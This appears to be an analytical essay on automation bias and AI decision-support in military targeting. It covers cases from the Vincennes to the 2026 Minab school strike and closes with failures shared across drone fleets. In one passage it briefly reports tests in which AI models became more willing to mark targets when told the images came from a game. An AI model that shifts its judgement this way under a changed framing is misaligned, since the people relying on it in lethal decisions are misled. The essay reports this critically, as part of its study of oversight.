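On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's crew had misread largely correct computer data, whereas the Patriot crews had believed a computer that was wrong.

The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks many aircraft at once and displays their position, speed and altitude. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found that Aegis had worked as designed and collected accurate data. But the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats during the seven minutes the airliner was in the air. One of its two guns had jammed, and the ship was turning hard to keep the other pointed at the gunboats.

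The misidentification began just after the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's military and civilian aircraft shared. An operator picked up an IFF code that Iranian F-14 fighters used and labelled the contact an F-14. The airliner was not sending this code. The operator's equipment did not follow a moving target unless he adjusted it by hand, so the signal may have come from a military aircraft still on the ground. One officer suggested the contact might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the operations room questioned the label.

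In the last minutes, a petty officer kept reporting that the aircraft was descending and speeding up towards the ship, though his own screen showed it climbing steadily. The officer who advised the captain on air threats had the altitude on his console, but he passed the report on without looking, and later said that he'd had "no reason to doubt them". The captain had already held his fire once, when the aircraft was 20 miles away, because his crew had detected no radar signals from it. He ordered the crew to fire when it was about nine miles away, seven minutes and five seconds after the ship had first detected it.

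Navy medical experts suggested that the petty officer had experienced "scenario fulfilment", in which a person under stress expects an attack and misperceives data that don't fit. Ding favours explanations involving the displays. By one reconstruction, Aegis automatically gave the airliner a new track number, and the old number then went to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. Anyone who looked up the old number would have seen a descent. Someone may also have mistaken the airliner's falling distance for a falling altitude. The display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare successive readings in their heads. Stress and poor displays could both have contributed, since a crew that expects an attack is less likely to recheck a confusing number.

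Senior officers disagreed about how much the error mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the altitude report probably did not settle the decision, because the captain would have treated any unidentified aircraft on that course as a threat. General George Crist of Central Command thought it may have been pivotal. The crew of at least one other US ship nearby had the same information and interpreted it correctly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tragedy Without Blame*.

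The false account of the flight also persisted after the attack. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe first told the public the plane had been diving outside its normal air corridor. The investigation found that it had been climbing inside the corridor.

Crowe's review of the Vincennes case states that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and left that judgement to people. The crew failed to use correct numbers, but the system never gave them a correct recommendation to overrule. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) therefore goes too far in saying that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the result.

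### When nobody stops the weapon

Some weapons fire too fast for anyone to intervene. On 12 October 2007, a computerised 35 mm anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers during an exercise at Lohatlha. Early press reports suggested that a software fault had made it fire uncontrollably, but the army's inquiry blamed a mechanical fault, in which a small pin sheared and the gun swung past its safety limits towards the neighbouring guns. People still dispute the cause, so the accident is weak evidence of how often software fails. It is better evidence of how little time operators have to intervene. The two barrels of such a gun together fire about 18 rounds a second, so a soldier who reacted within one second would still have been too late to prevent many of them.

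In a more recent case, on 22 December 2024, the US cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea while Houthi forces in Yemen were attacking its carrier group. The crew had mistaken the jet for a Houthi anti-ship missile, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system was malfunctioning, which made the returning jets appear as unknown contacts, and that a new shift had just taken over and did not know about the malfunction. Both aviators ejected and survived. The ship also fired at a second jet, which escaped.

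Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that a voice on the operations room radio said, "Stop shooting at us." Word spread that this might be friendly fire, but the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. According to Task & Purpose, the investigation found that the commanding officer's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and that action at several levels could have prevented it.

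### The USS Stark and too little reliance

Operators can also cause deaths by relying on automation too little. On 17 May 1987, an Iraqi fighter hit the US frigate *Stark* with two missiles in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The ship never fired a weapon. Its Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, stayed in stand-by throughout the attack. The Department of the Navy (2018) has released the navy's investigation, which reconstructs the evening almost minute by minute.

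| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20:50 | The sailor who operated the Phalanx left for the toilet, and nobody took over his post |
| 20:58 | The ship first detected the jet |
| 21:03 | A sailor asked to send the jet a warning, and the officer in charge told him to wait |
| 21:05 | The jet turned towards the ship, and nobody in the operations room noticed |
| 21:07 | The officer saw the turn and began to prepare the ship, at about the time the jet launched its first missile |
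| 21:08 | The jet launched its second missile |
| 21:09 | Both missiles hit |

The crew tracked the jet for several minutes but failed at the first step because they assumed it would fly past. When the officer finally told a colleague to take the weapons console, the ship's second-in-command was sitting there, having come in to discuss administrative matters.

The Phalanx might not have saved the ship even in automatic mode, because it had intermittently failed a system test, the crew had not fired it for training or calibration since March, and the ship did not turn to give its weapons a clear line of fire. But it had no chance to work because the crew had not set it to automatic. The captain told reporters that they normally kept it in manual mode because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S.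 Skipper Says*. Keeping it in manual lowered the risk of shooting down a harmless aircraft but raised the risk of failing to stop a missile.

After the attack, US commanders in the Gulf received revised rules of engagement, which emphasised that they did not have to wait until someone shot at them, according to the Department of Defense investigation. The *Vincennes* shot down the airliner less than 14 months later. The timing doesn't prove that the new rules caused the second disaster, but crews who learn to fire sooner will generally shoot at more targets by mistake. Teaching them to distrust automation would lead to the opposite mistake, failing to fire at a real threat, so a remedy has to help people tell when the system is right.

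### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately. It can lead people to act on a wrong output, as the crew did with the Tornado, or to do nothing because no alarm has sounded. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice when the evidence favours relying on it.

Horowitz and Kahn measured how readily people rely on AI advice in an experiment with about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or to an enemy, using visible features such as the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with either 10 or 7 seconds for each.

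In most rounds, an adviser then offered an identification, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied three things:

- whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst
- whether it had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing
- whether its advice was right or wrong.

In the control rounds, participants received no advice and their first answer stood.

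The researchers also scored each person's AI background by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. Their model estimates that people with the least background changed their answer after AI advice 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

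Self-confidence also affected how often people changed their answer after AI advice. Those who got every practice round right did so about 18 percent of the time, compared with over 25 percent for those who got none right.

These figures measure how much participants relied on AI, and relying on it is not always a mistake. The advice was right in about half the rounds. The average participant got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing between two options, and someone who can hardly do the task has good reason to listen to a well-tested adviser.

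Kahn and colleagues repeated the test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture.

| Measure | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 52% | 77% |
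| Rounds with AI advice in which people switched to a wrong answer | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of switching when the AI was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Rounds with AI advice in which the AI was right and people did not switch | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the comparison group. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the comparison group did so almost equally often for both.

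The researchers treat the last row as algorithm aversion and conclude that people rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. The number of rounds suggests that they overestimated the rejections. The 702 members of the public should have received AI advice in about 1,560 of the easier rounds, and the study counts 1,592, so it seems to include rounds in which people already agreed with the AI and had no reason to switch.

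The finding on wrong advice is more solid, but its cause is unclear. The cadets were better at recognising aircraft and knew more about AI, yet neither practice scores nor AI background predicted who followed wrong advice once the researchers accounted for the difference between the groups. The public also took the test three years before the cadets did. The cadets were volunteers who earned a little course credit and faced no danger, so the result may not hold for a tired crew in combat.

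Better software may make human checking worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Fewer errors can still get through overall. If software errs once in 100 cases and operators catch half the errors, one case in 200 goes wrong. If better software errs once in 1,000 cases and operators catch only a tenth of the errors, slightly fewer than one case in 1,000 goes wrong. But the operators then add little protection, and a commander who expects them to catch half the errors will underestimate the risk.

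### Evidence for the remedies

Training has the most direct experimental support, because the West Point results are consistent with a benefit, but they do not show which part of a cadet's education helped. The content of training matters, since the Patriot crew were fully trained and had learned to trust the system. Practice with false alarms would have addressed that trust more directly than more drills in reacting quickly. A short introduction to AI could even backfire if it teaches people just enough to make them overconfident. Horowitz and Kahn's curve makes this plausible, but they compared different people and did not follow anyone through a course.

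Crews also need to train with the units around them. The navy blamed the *Gettysburg*'s shootdown of an F/A-18 partly on a lack of integrated training between the cruiser and the carrier group, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

The best evidence on interface design comes from the accidents. After the *Vincennes* disaster, Crowe recommended that the navy look into showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen, and that it separate crucial information from the rest. An arrow beside the airliner's track would have contradicted the petty officer's report in front of the whole command team, although we can't know whether they would have noticed it.

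Extra information does not always help. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found the most effective designs prompt users to verify a result independently. The review also found that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding. If a Patriot display had given "no IFF reply" as a reason for its classification, the crew might have become more confident in that classification. A prompt to check whether the battery had the current codes would have been more useful.

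Slower modes give people more time, and the Tornado inquiry offers unusually specific evidence that this can help. The Ministry of Defence concluded that if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Extra time was not enough on the *Vincennes*, where each new radar reading showed a higher altitude but the people reporting to the captain did not use the readings. Delay can also be dangerous, because if the Tornado had been a real radar-homing missile, it could have killed the crew while they waited. Slower modes therefore make most sense where real attacks are rare and friendly aircraft are common, as they were for Patriot batteries in Iraq.

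A second check helps only if it can fail separately from the first. Suppose each of two batteries mistakes a friendly jet for a missile once in 100 passes. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same jet once in 10,000 passes. If the same radar interference fools both, they could both be wrong nearly once in 100 passes, and the second battery's agreement adds almost no evidence. The officer on the *Vincennes* repeated the altitude report without looking at his own console. He added no check, but his rank made the report more convincing to the captain.

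The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado lacked the wider air picture, which would have been a better check because it draws on different information. The person checking must also be willing to object. The *Gettysburg* investigation found a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that people did not challenge the decision strongly enough. Such a check takes time, which staff who approve targets hours before a strike usually have but an air-defence crew may not.

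## How decision-support systems lead people to wrong targets

Decision-support systems can propose more targets than staff have time to check before a strike. They also affect the quality of the checks, because analysts, lawyers and commanders rarely see the place they are about to attack and rely on records, scores and summaries of it.

### From a record to a strike

Suppose a 2019 intelligence report says that a house "may have hosted a militia radio post for a few weeks", and a clerk enters the house in a database as "radio post". In 2020, a family moves into the house and stays. Years later, a scoring program ranks the house highly because phones linked to the militia often connect to a nearby mast, and a language model condenses the file into two sentences. An analyst nominates the house as a target, a lawyer confirms that the law permits attacks on military radio posts, and a commander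 approves the strike.

| Stage | What happens | How a mistake can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Databases and sensors | Supply records, images and intercepted signals | The record is out of date, or a newer one sits in a separate system |
| Scoring model | Ranks people or places by their likeness to known targets | It relies on a poor proxy, such as the phone mast near the house |
| Language model | Summarises the file or answers questions about it | The summary drops "may have" or adds a detail that no source contains |
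| Analyst | Compares the nomination with the evidence | The evidence on the screen comes from the same old record |
| Lawyer | Applies the law to the facts in the file | The legal reasoning is sound but the facts are wrong |
| Commander | Decides whether to attack | The file no longer shows the doubts of the first report |

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for talks at the United Nations, points out that a commander in this position judges legality from a description of the facts and has no way to check that description. The commander can still ask how old the record is and whether anyone has looked at the house recently, but this helps only if there is time and someone can find the answers.

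Outdated records have long been a problem for US targeting. The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often depends on manual entries. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says that in the mid-2010s some targeting data for places such as Syria were 10 or 20 years old. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, staff began updating several thousand targets there, and the critical work took more than a year. A more automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. MIDB also holds the no-strike lists of protected sites, so checking a target against those lists may not help if the same database still records a school as a barracks.

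### Review time and volume

If software nominates 300 targets a day and 10 percent are wrong, the day's list contains 30 wrong targets. If reviewers catch a share c of them, commanders approve the remaining 30 × (1 − c). That is three wrong targets a day when reviewers catch 90 percent, and 24 when they catch 20 percent.

The share of wrong nominations that reviewers catch depends partly on how long they can spend on each case. Ten reviewers who each work eight hours have a total of 4,800 minutes. The table divides those minutes among different numbers of nominations. It assumes that 10 percent of nominations are wrong, that reviewers never reject a correct one, and that commanders approve every nomination the reviewers don't reject. The shares caught are invented.

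| Nominations a day | Minutes per case | Wrong nominations | Share caught | Wrong targets approved | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 160 | 3 | 90% | 0.3 | 1% |
| 300 | 16 | 30 | 50% | 15 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 4.8 | 100 | 20% | 80 | 8% |

Between the first row and the last, the number of nominations increases about 33-fold and the number of wrong targets approved increases more than 260-fold. Better software would not necessarily prevent this. If developers cut the error rate from 10 to 2 percent and commanders respond by asking for ten times as many targets, a list of 300 nominations with 30 wrong ones becomes a list of 3,000 with 60 wrong ones.

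Armed forces buy these systems largely for speed. Human Rights Watch cites Project ASGARD, a British prototype that its promoters said in 2025 cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published by the Los Angeles Times, reports that Maven saved similar amounts of time on the target lists for Iran. Faster preparation doesn't have to mean less review, because staff could spend the saved hours on checking if commanders kept the number of targets the same.

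International humanitarian law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and what is feasible depends on the circumstances. Human Rights Watch argues that a military can't excuse skipped checks by citing time pressure that its own choice of method created. A commander could answer that the enemy also creates time pressure, since it can hit back if the opening attack is slow. That answer is stronger for a mobile missile launcher than for a building that has stood for years.

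More review time helps only if reviewers have new information to examine. An analyst who rereads an old record for two hours may be no more likely to find the mistake than one who reads it for two minutes.

### Lavender and The Gospel in Gaza

In April 2024, the magazine +972 published the best-known account of software that nominates people as targets, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The Guardian reported on the same testimony. According to the officers, the software, called Lavender, scored almost everyone in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. Changing phones often and being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant were reportedly among the features that could raise a score. These are proxies for membership in an armed group, and many civilians also change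 phones and addresses in wartime.

The officers said the army had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand, found about 90 percent were correct, and then let units use the lists widely. If that rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. The true figure could be higher. One source said the training data had counted some civil defence workers as Hamas operatives, and if the checkers used the same loose definition, they would have marked such people as correct. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so the estimate is not a count of wrongful deaths.

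One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. At that pace, one person could review 300 nominations in 100 minutes. The check would catch a woman whom the software had marked by mistake, but not a man who shared a militant's name or had inherited a militant's phone. A third program, Where's Daddy?, sent an alert when a marked man entered his home. Officers said that hours could pass between the alert and the bombing, and that some strikes killed a family after the man had left.

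The Gospel proposes buildings and other structures as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that the army had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that its software produced 100 in a single day during the 2021 war. The journalists gave an error rate for Lavender but not for The Gospel.

Human Rights Watch found that Israel has used four digital tools in Gaza that rely on faulty data and inexact approximations, which raises the risk to civilians. One of them used mobile phones to estimate how many residents had left an area. This method is unreliable when the power is out, because it misses families whose phones have run out of battery.

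The Israeli military denies much of this. It says that it does not use AI to identify militants, that Lavender is a database, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Calling Lavender a database doesn't settle the matter, since a database can also store scores. The Guardian found a recorded lecture from 2023 in which an Israeli intelligence officer described a machine-learning tool that finds new suspects by their similarity to known ones. But the officer also said that people make the decisions, and the lecture does not show how units used Lavender later. The figures of 10 percent and 20 seconds come from anonymous testimony about the early part of the war. The system's logs could confirm or refute them, but Israel has not published any.

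### The school in Minab

The Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab had been mislabelled long before the war. Two US Tomahawk missiles hit it on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US campaign against Iran. The Los Angeles Times puts the death toll at more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* cites Iranian state media's count of 168 children and 14 teachers, and Amnesty International's count of 156 people, including 120 children. A July letter from US senators gave a total of at least 175, according to a summary from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's office, *Gillibrand, Colleagues Demand Pentagon Release Long-Awaited Report On U.S. Bombing* (2026).

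The school building had once stood inside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Satellite images show that a wall separated it from the compound by about 2016, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. The school had its own website, according to a Reuters investigation cited by Air Force Times.

The analyst's unseen note dates from 2019, and the tool that held it had no link to the official database. The Los Angeles Times reports that staff reviewed the building several more times over the following years without correcting its entry. Before the war, analysts updated mobile and higher-threat targets first and left many fixed sites for later. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) relays a CNN report that the target-development platform carried alerts about records that needed rechecking, and that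 senior commanders set these alerts aside. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency".

Staff cuts had removed another possible check. Central Command had reduced its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the site. These reviews were routine but not mandatory, and it's unclear whether one would have raised doubts about the school.

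There is strong evidence that outdated data contributed to the strike, though the Pentagon has not confirmed it. Public images show that the site had changed, and officials have told several news organisations that the targeting record had not been updated. By these accounts, the record was wrong before it was entered into Maven, so AI did not create the original error.

AI may have made the error harder to catch, but this is less certain. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. If so, the failure resembled automation bias, because people took the lack of a warning as a sign that the data were sound. Palantir, which makes Maven, says it is not responsible for the underlying data and there is no evidence its software was at fault. Shortly after the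 strike, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was an unlikely cause and human error was more likely. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg had seen far more of the investigation, so their account deserves more weight, but they were anonymous and nobody outside the government can check their account against the findings.

Nobody has established publicly whether an algorithm recommended the school. The Los Angeles Times reported that the site went into Maven with other potential targets and "ultimately emerged" as one of those recommended for the first day. This could mean that software ranked it highly or that staff picked it from a list. It is also unknown whether a language model processed the file or whether the people who approved the strike saw an alert about the record. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether anyone had used AI to identify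 the school as a target.

The investigator, an Air Force general from outside Central Command, submitted a report in April, and Central Command has held it since. Cohen found in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* that by early July nobody had ordered the usual final stage of damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. A US official told him that the independent investigation replaced that stage.

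In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. In October The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that advisers to the defence secretary wanted to withhold the report until after the elections. On 22 November, after the elections, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), citing The Atlantic, noted that the Pentagon had still not explained what caused the strike.

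Congress may force the report's release through the annual defence bill, which was still unsettled on 17 November, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). The House version would give a congressional committee the final report within 30 days of its completion. The 30 days would not start until the investigation ends, and the Pentagon says it is still going on.

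### Language models and agents in US targeting

Maven combines more than 150 data sources and includes Anthropic's Claude as its language model. Accounts conflict on what Claude did during the Iran campaign. The Decoder credited Claude with the roughly 1,000 targets suggested on the first day. The New York Times wrote that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Someone must investigate a point of interest before it becomes a target, so the two accounts imply very different amounts of human work.

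In June, the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents for battle management, decision support and targeting. An agent is a program that carries out a series of steps towards a goal, such as searching for records, comparing them and drafting a plan. According to NDTV, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said that human judgement would stay at the centre of every targeting decision. The revised US targeting doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight.

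A database search returns existing records, but a language model summarizing reports writes new text and can state something that none of them contain. If each sentence links to its source, an analyst can catch these errors. Links help less with omissions, because a caveat missing from the summary has no link to follow. To find it, the analyst has to read the original reports, which takes the time the summary was meant to save.

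A summary can also make evidence look stronger than it is. Three reports that all repeat one informant's single observation may be summarized as "three reports confirm". The wording of a request also affects a model's answer. In the Vals tests described earlier, several models became far more willing to mark targets when the testers said the images came from a game. A staff officer who asks a model why a building is a military site may likewise get a different answer from one who asks what the building is.

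When an AI agent develops a plan in several steps, the commander may see only the final plan. If the agent takes five steps and gets each one right 98 percent of the time, independently of the others, about one plan in ten contains a mistake. The commander may see that the weapon suits the building without learning that the agent retrieved the wrong building in the first step.

No public account traces a wrong strike in Iran to something a language model invented. This is weak reassurance, because the military has investigated few strikes. The Intercept (2026) quotes the head of Central Command telling senators in May that there was one active civilian casualty investigation from 13,629 munitions. An error rate can't be calculated from those numbers, because they leave out any mistakes in strikes that nobody has examined.

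### Using the same tools to catch mistakes

Software that speeds up target nominations can also look for reasons to reject them. It could compare every target with recent satellite images, public maps and school websites, and hold back any target where the sources conflict. A simple check of this kind might have worked in Minab, because the walls, the pitch and the website were publicly visible. Semafor points out that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new images with old ones. Software can make that comparison for thousands of sites.

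Such a checker would also let reviewers spend more time on the nominations most likely to be wrong. In the earlier example, ten reviewers had less than five minutes for each of 1,000 nominations, and 80 of the 100 wrong ones got through. If a checker flags 80 of the wrong nominations and 45 of the correct ones, the reviewers can spend 38 minutes on each of these 125 cases. If they then catch 70 percent of the flagged mistakes, 44 wrong targets get through instead of 80. These numbers are also invented, and the gain depends on people acting on the flags. If commanders approve the flagged cases without scrutiny and staff skip the rest because they trust the checker, all 100 get through.

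There is little direct evidence for these benefits. After the Minab strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and looks for factors that would rule it out. One person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many it had caught or missed, or how many of its alarms were false. The 2021 US test is better evidence that combining analysts and software can work, because together they were more precise than either alone. But it measured how well they found objects in images, which is easier than judging what a building is used for.

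The alerts in the Iranian target records suggest that software can identify stale intelligence before a strike, but commanders were free to set the alerts aside and reportedly did. An alert would slow a strike more reliably if the system blocked approval until a named person had looked at a recent image and recorded the result. Such a block suits a fixed building, but it could give a mobile launcher time to escape.

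Lawfare argues that the US military already has the tools to use AI responsibly and lacks only the institutional commitment. Human Rights Watch (2026) likewise notes that US forces had improved their targeting in recent years by using several intelligence sources and teams that advised on civilians. But its briefing to the UN calls for a moratorium on using AI as a basis for targeting decisions until states meet conditions that include reliable data and meaningful human control. The Minab case supports Lawfare's point about commitment, since people had already recorded the warning signs. It gives less support to the claim that the tools were adequate, because the analyst's note was in a system that was not linked to the targeting database.

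A July bill in Congress would require a second source that does not use AI. Checking a target against MIDB might meet that requirement because its entries are made manually, but in Minab that check would have confirmed the mistake. Comparing a recent photograph with the old one would have been a better check, whether a person or a program did it.

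## How one fault spreads through software, fleets and organisations

When hundreds of weapons run the same program, one flaw in it can cause many wrong attacks before anyone understands what is happening, whereas a commander who approves a strike because of an outdated record makes one mistake. Researchers disagree about whether careful organisations can prevent such accidents or only make them rarer.

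### Normal accidents and high-reliability organisations

In the 1980s the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will have serious accidents however well people run them. His normal accident theory applies to systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways nobody foresaw. In a tightly coupled system, parts are linked so closely that a fault spreads before anyone can intervene. Ding's *Machine Failing* gives the example of a false alert in 1979, when US warning computers reported a major Soviet nuclear attack and the United States began taking steps to retaliate. By Ding's account, data from a training tape had entered the system just as a circuit in a ground station briefly failed.

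Perrow thought that tight coupling and complexity call for opposite kinds of management. A tightly coupled system requires central control because someone has to act at once for the whole system, while a complex one requires local control because only the people close to a problem understand it. Suppose a swarm of drones starts attacking the wrong vehicles. Headquarters could order every drone to stop, but this would also ground the ones protecting its own troops. A technician with the unit may know that only the drones with a new map are affected, but can't explain this to headquarters in time.

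Other researchers replied that some organisations handle dangerous technology with very few accidents. Their main military examples are the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers and submarines. In these high-reliability organisations, senior officers defer to whoever knows most about a problem, crews study small failures before they become large ones, and authority moves between the centre and the front line depending on the situation. Experienced operators may depart from a procedure when following it would be dangerous.

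The two schools make different predictions about autonomous weapons.

| | Normal accident theory | High-reliability research |
|---|---|---|
| Accident record | Serious accidents continue even in well-run units | Well-run units have far fewer accidents with the same weapon |
| Typical cause | Several small faults combine in a way nobody foresaw | People fail to report, practise for or correct a hazard |
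| Best remedy | Simpler weapons, and more time between a fault and its effects | Experienced crews, frequent exercises and study of near misses |
| Evidence against it | Complex, fast weapons fight for many years without a serious accident, or inquiries keep finding known faults that someone could have fixed | Units with good habits have as many accidents as units without them |

Nobody outside the armed forces can run these tests properly, because militaries rarely publish how many hours a weapon operated or how many near misses it had. Normal accident theory is also hard to refute unless its supporters specify a time period. A weapon with a 1 percent chance of a serious accident each year has about a 40 percent chance of at least one in 50 years, while a weapon with a 0.1 percent yearly chance has about a 5 percent chance. An accident is eventually "inevitable" with either weapon, even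 though the second is much safer.

The safety record of carriers and submarines may not carry over to autonomous weapons. Ding notes that many of the military operations in this research, such as flying outside combat, protected safety from competing goals. A unit at war has to accept some danger to its own side. And if a weapon has no link to its operator, no experienced person can improvise when something goes wrong, so the organisation can use its expertise only before launch and after the attack.

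### The harm done before someone intervenes

Scharre accepts that complex weapons will sometimes fail, and asks how much harm each failure can do. In his account, people control an autonomous system by predicting where it will fail and keeping it out of those situations, and by correcting it when it fails anyway. They cannot correct a weapon that has no communications link, so in the worst case it keeps attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition.

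The expected number of wrongful attacks is the number of units multiplied by the attacks each makes per hour, the share of attacks the flaw affects, and the hours until someone stops the attacks. If 200 units each make two attacks an hour, a flaw affects 5 percent of attacks, and people take 30 minutes to stop them, the expected number is 200 × 2 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 10. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

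| Situation | Wrongful attacks |
|---|---|
| Original example | 10 |
| People stop the units after 6 minutes | 2 |
| Jamming delays the order to stop for 3 hours | 60 |
| The commander launches only 40 units | 2 |
| The flaw affects every attack | 200 |

If each of the 200 units carries two munitions, all of them run out after an hour, so the total can't exceed 20 however long the jamming lasts.

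The flaw in the last row would probably cause less harm than the table suggests, because people would notice it sooner. If they stopped the units after one minute, there would be about seven wrongful attacks, fewer than in the original example. A flaw that affects one attack in 20 takes longer to notice, because the other 19 look right and a commander may take the first bad report for an ordinary error. It takes longer still with munitions that have no radio link.

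Requiring a person to approve each attack lowers the total only by the number of errors that person catches. If approvers caught half the errors in the example, five would still get through in the same half hour. But approval also slows the attacks, which gives everyone more time to notice a pattern.

Scharre's argument is about worst cases, so evidence that autonomous weapons make fewer mistakes on average does not refute it. A weapon can have a lower error rate than a human crew and still do more damage when it fails. He thinks the risk may be manageable for very simple autonomous weapons used in limited, controlled settings. He wrote in 2016 that autonomous weapons generally did not exist. That is no longer true, but the calculation doesn't depend on it.

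### Identical units that fail together

A common-cause failure occurs when many units fail at once because they share a flaw. Suppose one commander has 100 drones, each with an independent 1 percent chance of failing on a mission. A second commander has 100 identical drones with a shared flaw that makes them all fail together on 1 percent of missions. Both commanders lose one drone per mission on average.

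| Outcome of one mission | Independent failures | Shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that no drone fails | 37% | 99% |
| Chance that 5 or more fail | 0.3% | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | Practically zero | 1% |

The second fleet will usually look safer. After 50 missions, its commander has about a 60 percent chance of having seen no failures, while the first fleet's commander will have seen about 50. Most real fleets lie between the two. But even if only a tenth of the risk comes from a shared flaw, each mission still has a one in 1,000 chance that every drone fails.

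Shared flaws are also harder to find by testing. If testers fly 100 identical drones over the same range on the same afternoon, they get 100 chances to find a loose wire but only about one to find a flaw that appears in fog. To be 95 percent confident that a shared flaw causes failures on fewer than 1 percent of missions, they would need about 300 missions without a failure, with the conditions for each mission sampled independently from those the fleet will face.

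Scharre's greatest concern is mass fratricide, in which many weapons turn on their own side at once because of hacking, enemy manipulation, a software error or an unexpected interaction with their surroundings. There is no public record of this happening. Most known fleet-wide failures have been losses of communication. *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX* (Jeans, 2026) reports that a global failure of the Starlink satellite network in August 2025 left two dozen US Navy drone boats drifting off California for almost an hour. According to Futurism's *Pentagon Disturbed as Its Fleet of Drones Is Left Bobbing*, a report on tests that April had already warned the navy that Starlink struggled when several vehicles used it together.

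Ukraine had a more costly failure on the night of 14 October 2026. Drones across the country that were flying faster than about 160 km/h lost their connection to Starshield, the military version of Starlink, and drifted until they crashed, according to Mint's *Elon Musk shifts the blame for throttling Starshield in Ukraine*. NDTV's *Ukraine's Drones Drop Like Flies From Sky After Starshield Disruption* cites a commander who told The New York Times that Ukrainian troops lost drones worth more than $1 million and that his units stopped almost all operations for three days.

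This may have been deliberate. Ukrainian officials fear that Washington restricted the service to put pressure on Kyiv. The White House denied any change, but the US secretary of state said that a slowdown had "sort of happened". Whether the cause was deliberate or technical, the effect on the crews was the same, because all their drones depended on one network that somebody else controlled.

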